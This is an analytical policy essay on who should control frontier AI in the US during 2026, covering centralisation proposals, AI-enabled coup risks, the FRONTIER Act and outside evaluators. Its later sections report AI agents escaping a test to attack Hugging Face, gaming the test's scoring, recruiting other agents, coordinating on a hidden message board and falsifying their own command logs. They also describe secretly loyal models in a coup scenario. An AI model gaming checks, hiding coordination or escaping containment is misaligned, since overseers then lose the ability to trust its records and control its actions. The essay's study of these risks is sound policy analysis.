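The best-known argument for central control is *IV. The Project*, part of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US would have some form of government project to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would find trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the companies might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than being literally nationalised. Leicht also thinks state control is coming whether people like it or not, but he doesn't share Aschenbrenner's view that a single project is the only sane option.

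Aschenbrenner thought the risk of theft was almost enough to settle the matter. He argued that a start-up can't hold off the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Doing so would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work in rooms built for classified material, and physical protection of the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and says all the frontier laboratories are already "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party.

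The companies' record partly supports this argument, since unauthorised users reportedly got into Mythos within weeks of its launch. But Soviet spies also got into the government-run Manhattan Project. And an agency could vet staff and protect data centres without deciding who may use the models.

Aschenbrenner's argument about racing is harder to dismiss. A laboratory may need to pause to fix a safety problem, but it loses ground to its rivals if it pauses alone. A single authority could make them all pause. In 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned training run after the attack on Hugging Face, but nothing obliged its rivals to do the same.

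A single authority could also make everyone develop AI faster. Aschenbrenner wants his project to beat China and put the economy on a war footing, so it would end the race between American companies but intensify the one between countries. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his co-authors warned in a 2025 paper that such a project risks "prompting hostile countermeasures and escalating tensions", as Fortune (2025) reported.

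Aschenbrenner also thinks private companies lack a mandate to control superintelligence. He expects it to be the most powerful weapon of its time, and democracies put elected governments in charge of their weapons. The US has laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, and he trusts these much more than the governance arrangements AI companies have invented for themselves. But this is an argument for constitutional government as a whole, including Congress and the courts, and it gives little reason to trust the intelligence agencies in particular. Aschenbrenner partly agrees. He notes that Congress and even the vice-president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of a government AI project. He also isn't confident that such a project would be competent.

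A 2026 version of the proposal is still framed around rivalry with China but drops most of the secrecy. In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham, a recent politics graduate, calls for a national consortium to help the US develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The Defense Department would oversee the consortium, but companies would hold most of the seats on its board. The consortium could not build AGI products of its own, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

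Pham's main model is SEMATECH, a consortium of fourteen American chip companies that the Defense Department helped fund after Japan took much of their market. In 1994 its board voted to stop taking federal money after 1996, so government programmes that begin with a security scare don't always become permanent. But SEMATECH's members paid half of its $200 million annual budget, and it placed no controls on other companies. Both probably made it easier to end than a system of controls would be.

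### Public ownership for other reasons

Other people want the state to take over AI companies without putting the security agencies in charge. In August, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders published *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that if investors decide the companies will never make enough money, the government should take them over as they fail. Model developers would work in something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and public utilities would run the data centres. Schneier and Sanders want open models without advertising, trained on properly licensed data.

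This is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's project, which is to build superintelligence quickly under tight security. Schneier and Sanders call the goal of supplanting humans with AGI "fanciful and anti-social". In a companion essay, they cite China's open-weight models as evidence of "the futility of keeping AI tech as national secrets".

Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes an economic argument. AI companies hope to replace large numbers of workers, and AI stocks make up roughly a third of the stock market, so a crash would hurt many people who had no part in the boom. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and senior Trump officials have reportedly held early talks about taking stakes, according to Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute. Leicht opposes government stakes too, and argued on ChinaTalk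 that equity or "golden shares" would backfire.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying their owners, which he calls a "sovereignty question." The law doesn't support this, because the Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953 and the Constitution requires compensation. The plan also conflicts with one of his own complaints, that AI is becoming embedded in what he calls the Security State, because the Act would give the companies to the president, who commands the Security State.

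Schneier and Sanders have a milder version of the same problem. They rely on Congress for oversight, but since the Supreme Court's June ruling on independent agencies, a president could probably dismiss the head of a public AI laboratory at will. The same officials could still be in charge under public ownership, even though it would change who gets the profits.

### Mistakes, favourites and lost competition

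Officials who decide in secret are likely to stay wrong longer, because fewer people can correct them. When the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had misbehaved in its hacking exercise, it published the exact prompt it had given them. Schneier read the prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules, not broken them. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not published theirs. The institute is a government body, so governments aren't always more secretive than companies. But outsiders can't check a classified test, and Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmark that the National Security Agency uses to designate models.

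Secrecy may also reduce public trust in AI. An article in Lawfare compares a Manhattan Project for AI with nuclear power, which has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust partly because people associated it with the bomb. The comparison is loose because cost overruns also hurt nuclear power. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

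A government that controls access can also reward its friends and punish its critics. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. The best evidence for this is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which one of two courts found to be unlawful retaliation. Anthropic won in that court partly because the Pentagon's written reasons were thin. If officials excluded a company on classified grounds, the company would find it much harder to show a judge their real motive.

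Thierer objects to official control even when officials mean well. He thinks people find out which ideas work through competition. If the government owned part of an AI company, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and he expects them to decide for political reasons. He would address the risks with broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer's argument is persuasive against public ownership but less so against the security case. When a spy steals a model, much of the harm falls on people who never did business with the company, so competition alone gives the company too little reason to prevent theft. Londoño's objection doesn't have this weakness, because a government can enforce security rules and still accept clear limits on its power to punish.

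### AI-enabled coups

The most serious objection is that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. Anyone trying to take over a country has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers to control the streets and civil servants to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the plotters would need far fewer people.

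Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. Someone might secretly train a model to be loyal to one person, and that model might pass the loyalty on to later models it helped build. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and strategy.

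Company executives, like presidents, could do these things, and Aschenbrenner himself feared a coup by a chief executive, so the argument doesn't justify leaving AI to private companies. But a single project would make the danger worse, because it would put all the best models under one chain of command and leave nobody outside it with comparable systems to check or resist it. Aschenbrenner trusts generals to refuse illegal orders, but their refusal wouldn't help much if the government no longer needed them.

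Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. Sharing access is close to what Leicht wants, but he says little about the risk of theft. Every extra institution with access to a model is another place a spy could steal it from.

Nobody has yet attempted such a coup, and the argument assumes AI that could replace much of an army or civil service. But a successful coup might be impossible to reverse, so it makes sense to set limits before such systems exist.

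### Have the two camps acted together?

Leicht hopes that safety advocates and accelerationists will resist centralisation together. They used to argue about whether the government should oversee the testing of new models, as Lawfare explains. The Trump administration has since begun testing models itself, so this dispute matters less. Safety advocates now fear that officials will release models too hastily, while accelerationists fear that officials will withhold useful ones.

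On 9 September, groups on the left and right asked for the release of the secret testing framework in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). This is the clearest joint action since August. The letter's 28 signers included the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, and two free-market groups, the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some passages, but wanted to see the framework's standards and structure. They also argued that Congress needed to read the framework before writing its own rules.

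This supports Leicht only partly. Many of the signers are consumer and civil liberties groups that belong to neither camp. No AI company or investor signed, although Leicht considers companies such as Nvidia among the most capable defenders of open models. The signers also agreed only about openness, and none had to say whether the review should be stricter or more lenient.

A week later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations sent the Senate a very different letter, asking for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and protection for state AI laws that go further than federal ones. Only eight of the first letter's 28 signatories also signed this one, counting Demand Progress, whose political arm signed it. R Street and Americans for Prosperity were among those that did not sign.

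The two sides directly oppose each other on state laws. In January, the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), organised by Americans for Prosperity, called on Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* explains why that group, which opposes heavy AI regulation, signed the January letter. The group did not sign the September letter on the secret framework.

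Some safety advocates want the state to do much more than test models. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called for a ban on superintelligence in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). Whoever enforced such a ban, probably by monitoring large data centres around the world, would gain much of the power that Leicht wants to divide. Accelerationists could hardly support a ban, so their alliance with safety advocates works best on questions such as secrecy, where both sides lose from the current arrangement and neither has to give up its main aim.

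The September letter has achieved little so far. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. A month later the framework was still secret, and *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described a sustained push for answers by one party, the Democrats.

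The intelligence community's role has grown. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton now chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). This is close to what Leicht hoped the coalition would prevent, although the director of the civilian White House science office is still involved.

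### Is Leicht's middle position stable?

Leicht believes that the security risks are real and that the agencies responsible for handling them shouldn't hold sole authority. These beliefs are compatible. In 1946, nobody in Congress doubted that the atomic bomb was dangerous, but Congress still put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

The position is harder to maintain in practice, especially after an attack, when people want someone who can act that night, usually an agency with classified information and staff on duty. Leicht himself notes that once information is classified, the agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide, and outsiders can't check. He admits that none of his remedies is "government-proof" against determined officials, and he relies on many of them not wanting the job. That may be true of a Treasury Secretary who became involved because he was worried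 about banks, but it is less true of the Pentagon, which threatened Anthropic, excluded it and then defended the exclusion in two courts.

Leicht's position also depends on how much harm people will accept. The attacks of 2026 were alarming but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody, so his willingness to tolerate more misuse is still a respectable view. Few politicians would share it if someone used AI to design an epidemic. More powerful models would strengthen both sides of the argument, because both a thief and a president could do more damage with them.

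The case for central control is strongest in the first days of an emergency, when sharing a decision could lead to deaths. It is much weaker after a few weeks, when others have time to examine the evidence. Leicht's position would be easier to defend if an agency could restrict a model at once but needed another institution's consent to continue. The Commerce Department kept its controls on Fable 5 for eighteen days without needing anyone's consent.

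## Can civilian agencies and Congress limit the executive's control?

Congress could do a good deal to limit the executive's control of frontier models, but by the end of November 2026 it had passed no law doing so. Civilian agencies are a weaker check than Leicht hopes, because their heads answer to the same president as the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department houses the civilian testers he wants to protect, but also issued the order that took Fable 5 off the market.

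### How secrecy feeds on itself

Leicht's case for civilian agencies begins with the claim that classification concentrates expertise. When an agency classifies a test, only people with security clearances can see the results, so they learn things about the models that nobody else knows. Officials then give them the next problem because they understood the last one. Leicht expects the intelligence agencies to argue each time that only they have the insight, security and staff for the job, an argument that becomes more accurate with each task they take on.

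Executive Order 14409 took a first step in this direction. According to the Congressional Research Service's list of tasks, the NSA leads the work on the classified benchmark, together with White House offices, the Defense Department and the agency that defends civilian networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, appears only under the voluntary framework. The government's civilian testers therefore had a role in the framework but no assigned role in the benchmark that decides which models go through it.

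Secrecy doesn't always exclude civilians. Civilian staff can hold clearances, and members of Congress can see classified material without a clearance. After 1946 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept some of the country's most closely guarded secrets, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw it. Most of what the public knows about the AI attacks of 2026 came from the companies and the UK AI Security Institute, so American agencies don't yet control all the information. Leicht's worry would be much more serious if officials began classifying what companies find in their own tests.

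### CAISI's recovery

Leicht cites CAISI as a civilian agency that regained its place. The Biden administration set up its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't provide for public reporting or cover other frontier developers. After President Trump took office, the institute lost its director and much of its standing. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign models.

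Mythos made CAISI's skills valuable again. By May 2026 the agency had testing agreements with five leading developers, and it later tested GPT-5.6 and Chinese open models. Leicht concludes that officials will eventually bring back an agency that is good enough, even when they are frightened. CAISI's existing working relationships with the companies probably also helped when officials suddenly needed testers.

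The companies have their own reason to like CAISI, since a developer would naturally prefer a tester that can't block its models. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, OpenAI proposed in June that CAISI should carry out compulsory evaluations of the most capable models but should not be able to "approve or block deployments".

CAISI's legal basis is weak. It exists because Lutnick created it, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains, so a later secretary could close it. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June, would have written CAISI into law and given it $100 million a year. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor. The executive order gave several agencies more work but no new money.

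Even with a statute, CAISI would not be independent. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Lutnick, the current secretary, already oversees CAISI and signed the letter against Anthropic. CAISI is useful to Leicht's plan mainly because of its openness. Anyone can read its report on a Chinese model and dispute the method, which nobody outside the government can do with the NSA's benchmark.

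### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The June draft ran to 269 pages and also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. On 23 July Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a much shorter bill that turns one part of the draft into legislative text (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, said researchers and civil society groups had helped improve the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

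The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers listed above it in this table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
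| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit, and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess its safety |

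A company has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on research but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety framework, however capable its models were.

The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. This fills a gap in the executive order. Transformer quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten, who pointed out Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it.

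A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. The Commerce Secretary would choose this person without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the under secretary who runs export controls. The US Attorney General could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could sue too, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause theirs.

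The FRONTIER Act, the bill Leicht favours, omits two of his priorities. The June draft would have had CAISI license the verification organisations, but the bill gives that job to the Under Secretary and does not mention CAISI. The draft would also have banned retaliation against whistleblowers, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but the bill contains no such ban.

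### A lawful power to stop a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

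The Secretary could begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer could ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for another 90 as often as he liked if he made a new finding each time. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day and send an executive to prison for ten years.

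| | Export controls on Fable 5 | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The letter did not explain the danger | The order must describe the danger and what would end the restriction |
| Publicity | The letter was confidential | Commerce publishes final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
| Courts | No ruling before the controls ended | Full review only after a final order |
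| Congress | No formal role | Receives a copy within three days but has no vote |

This is a clear improvement on the June letter, but it would have given Anthropic less protection in court than it may appear from the table. Suppose Lutnick had used a provisional order on 12 June and Anthropic had asked for a hearing the same day. His decision would have been due on 12 July, twelve days after he lifted the controls. Until there was a final order, courts could have considered only constitutional claims. Anthropic would at least have known what it had to fix, and Lutnick would have had to claim a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. That claim is hard to justify for a jailbreak that mostly found software flaws other models could also find.

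The bill's best protection is an exclusivity clause. If officials, including the president, want to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, they may use only this section of the bill, and a developer could sue if they tried another route. But the clause covers only that reason for acting, so officials could still use export controls and say they were worried about foreign military intelligence, or about a risk that was serious but not catastrophic. The clause would also do little about requests like the one OpenAI received, since a company that would rather wait two weeks than annoy the government is unlikely to sue.

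Section 8 would also give the executive a new power to stop a developer from offering a model to Americans, or even from using or developing it internally. For someone who shares Leicht's fear of a lockdown, the bill's limits are probably worth the new power, because the officials of 2026 got most of what they wanted without any such limits. But the bill has one serious flaw. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order, but only if he has published methods for making one, so he could avoid the requirement by publishing none.

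Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He would attach these conditions to any restriction, whatever law officials relied on, which would close the gap in the exclusivity clause. He names two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this plan.

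Conner's override would be hard to use. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. When Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's national emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. A restriction that expires unless Congress votes to extend it would avoid this problem.

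Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) proposes a permanent statutory agency to review the security of frontier models from every developer. The agency would have emergency powers written for the purpose, with remedies proportionate to the problem. Section 8 partly allows for such remedies, because an order could cover only certain users, purposes or means of access, or apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. Lutnick could have used such an order to make Anthropic block risky coding requests from everyone until its new classifier was ready, while leaving the rest of Fable 5 running.

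Critics will say that the companies would capture such an agency, but Rasser replies that the present arrangement is worse. In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took his researchers' findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government acted against Anthropic within about a day. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the findings. Rasser's reply is fair as it applies to industry, but he also wants to protect the agency from politics, and the Supreme Court's June ruling on dismissals has made that harder. Published standards and written findings would probably protect the agency better than a fixed term for its director.

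### Should Congress pass an imperfect law quickly?

Leicht admits that waiting might produce a better law. He wants one soon anyway, because the executive will have gathered much more power by the time a new Congress has settled in. He also fears that Congress will otherwise act in the middle of a crisis, as it did with the PATRIOT Act.

On 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks, President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly widened the government's surveillance powers. The NSA later relied on one section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this only in 2013, and Congress ended the programme in 2015. So Leicht is right that a frightened Congress may give the executive broad powers, and that it can take years to withdraw them.

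But Congress passed the PATRIOT Act too fast. It at least gave many of the surveillance powers an end date, which forced it to review them, though it then made most of them permanent. The FRONTIER Act has no end date. Obernolte and Trahan also introduced the bill at a tense time, in July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, although they had published their draft before the summer's two big scares.

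Some of the bill's rules could become outdated. The Under Secretary may raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing power to build an equally capable model, and a dangerous one could then fall outside the law until Congress amended it. Daniel King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill's flexibility because it leaves technical standards to licensed assessors instead of fixing them in law. He is right about the standards, but the bill doesn't let the Under Secretary make the more important change to the threshold, which is lowering it.

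The more serious objection is to the bill's treatment of state laws. Section 9 would stop states from imposing new duties on developers related to catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. The ban would be permanent, whereas the June draft would have overridden a wider range of state laws for only three years.

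Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required the biggest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. Section 9 would bar the core of the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But the White House had already told Utah's Senate in February that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there. Waiting for the states is not a safe plan either, because Utah's experience suggests that the administration can stop some state laws without any federal statute.

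Members of both parties oppose overriding state laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. LawAI, a legal research group, thought that a bill like the draft would be "an excellent first step" if it overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan published a section-by-section summary under which more protective state laws would stand. Waiting may have helped, because the states would have lost this dispute if Congress had passed the July text in August, as Leicht wished.

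During the delay, between August and December, the White House kept its testing framework secret and the Director of National Intelligence took over its AI task force, much as Leicht feared. The FRONTIER Act has barely moved. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it had still not become law after the November midterms. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless they can attach its text to must-pass legislation in December.

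Leicht's case for speed is much stronger for some parts of the bill than for others. Congress doesn't need to know how AI will develop before it requires officials to explain their actions in writing, report them to Congress and let a judge review them. It could pass those rules on their own in a bill of a few pages. The case is weaker for overriding state laws, because nobody yet knows whether the federal rules that replace them will work.

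### Whistleblowers and incident investigators

Leicht wants to protect whistleblowers, including people whose work involves both AI companies and the defence establishment. The FRONTIER Act doesn't include this protection, so it would have to come from another law. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill before Congress that would protect people who report AI security weaknesses or violations. States could probably act too, because retaliation isn't among the three subjects that Section 9 would bar them from regulating.

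An ordinary whistleblower law would help least on classified projects, where Leicht is most worried. An engineer who learns that a company skipped a safety test can usually take the evidence to a regulator or a reporter. If the evidence is classified, giving it to a reporter may be a crime. The engineer would need a lawful way to take it to an inspector general or a committee of Congress, and protection from losing a security clearance as punishment. Because classified work requires a clearance, revoking it can end a career without a formal firing.

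Leicht's other model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It can recommend changes but not order them, so companies have less reason to treat its investigators as prosecutors. Congress took the board out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s so it could criticise the department freely. An AI investigator would need the same independence from Commerce and the NSA, since they test the AI models and might have missed the warning signs themselves.

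In 2026, incidents at four AI companies were linked to the same testing supplier, Irregular. Such a body, with subpoena power, could have requested all of Irregular's records after the first case and warned its other customers.

An AI investigator would depend on developers to report incidents, because these can be harder to notice than a plane crash. Two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report any "loss of control" of a model but doesn't define the term. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count, because OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test. Anthropic could argue that its own cases did not, because Claude had been told to attack and the internet connection was already open. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would leave incident reporting voluntary, according to IAPP's *Congressional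 stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. That would give an investigator even less information.

Compulsory reporting in Europe has similar gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the EU's rules in light of their purpose. It therefore makes sense for the law that creates the investigator to also require reporting of any case in which a model enters a system that its developer had no permission to test.

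An investigator would threaten the companies and agencies less than a regulator would, so creating one is probably the easiest of Leicht's proposals to pass. It would still be vulnerable to the president. In 2025 Trump dismissed the vice-chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

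## Can outside evaluators take over part of the government's role?

Outside evaluators can do much of the testing that Leicht doesn't want intelligence agencies alone to control, and some did it well in 2026. They can't yet replace the government's authority, because they get access to a company only when it invites them and usually publish only what it allows.

Leicht disputes the agencies' claim that only they are equipped to judge a frontier model. He argues that the young evaluation organisations are already the largest concentration of expertise outside the developers, and that "being better at evals than the NSA" turns the competence argument against the people who make it. If a market for evaluators' services grows faster than the state's own capacity, officials will struggle to explain why the work belongs in a secret agency. Civilian agencies with little money could also hire evaluators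 to form their own informed views.

But the NSA knows things about foreign hackers that no nonprofit does. It also keeps its benchmark classified, so nobody outside the government can show that a private test is better. Private evaluators have done much of their most original work on whether models do harmful things that nobody asked for. Executive Order 14409 doesn't direct the NSA to study this, since only hacking ability counts towards the order's threshold. Private evaluators are therefore more likely to take on work the agencies aren't doing than to take over the hacking tests.

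### How an independent verification organisation would work

In 2019 Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators for AI. The version behind the current bills owes more to Dean Ball, the former White House adviser. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, described a voluntary scheme that would work roughly like this:

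1. The government authorises several private bodies and continues to oversee them.
2. A developer chooses one of them and agrees to meet its standards.
3. The body checks that the developer takes more care than the law normally requires. It might look at how well the models resist jailbreaks, how the company detects misuse, and whether it gives the government new models to test.
4. A developer that passes gets protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.
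5. A developer that stops meeting the standards can lose its certificate, and the protection with it. A private body that overlooks violations can lose its authorisation.

If a criminal used a certified company's model to write software that shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the company. This protection is valuable to the developer, but it could leave victims without compensation if the criminal can't be found or can't pay.

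Ball wants several evaluators so that they compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. He also wants them to examine whole companies instead of single models, because developers update their models almost weekly and a threshold written for one generation may not suit the next. Developers could, however, choose the most lenient evaluator. Ball relies partly on government oversight to prevent this, so whoever authorises the evaluators has a good deal of power over them.

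The FRONTIER Act replaces Ball's incentive with a requirement that the largest developers hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The Commerce Department would issue the licences, which would give its Secretary some influence over the evaluators. The executive branch would therefore still decide whose tests count after the testing moved outside the government.

States have tried similar ideas. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have had the state attorney general designate the private bodies and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. Illinois has passed a law that will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries from 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have restricted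 state rules on outside audits, so the Illinois law's future depends partly on Congress.

Leicht also mentions that the White House is pursuing a self-regulatory organisation for AI, which he takes as a sign that some officials would rather not handle every strange new risk themselves. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, so they can't choose an easier regulator, as developers might under Ball's scheme. But an AI version would probably have only a handful of large members, which could easily dominate it.

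### What evaluators found in 2026

On 26 August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a hidden message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks.

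Some agents recruited others that had nearly used up their budgets, persuading them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but teach the group something. Agents also practised falsifying the records of their own commands, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small fakes of this kind. This matters for future investigators because these records are the main evidence of what a model did.

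Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators said they could not rule out that it had misled them, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This is a serious weakness in the method, though they deserve credit for being open about it.

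METR's other reviews looked at a company's own claims about safety. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI doing AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey about how people used Anthropic's model. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

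In November METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models "around twice" as fast since October 2025 as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

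In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on its expectations for future models. METR may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic also had its own forecasts.

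Outside evaluators also reported gaps in how developers monitor their AI agents.

The terms of access varied widely. The table includes an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger of agents going rogue inside four companies.

| Review | Company | Access | Time | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Pilot exercise with all four companies | One month covered | Nothing important beyond what METR noted |
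| Hugging Face investigation, August | OpenAI | More than 1,000 transcripts, and answers from staff | Six days on site | Some context on how the main model was trained and used |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic | Its internal risk report only | "Relatively lightweight" | None, though Anthropic could have vetoed publication |
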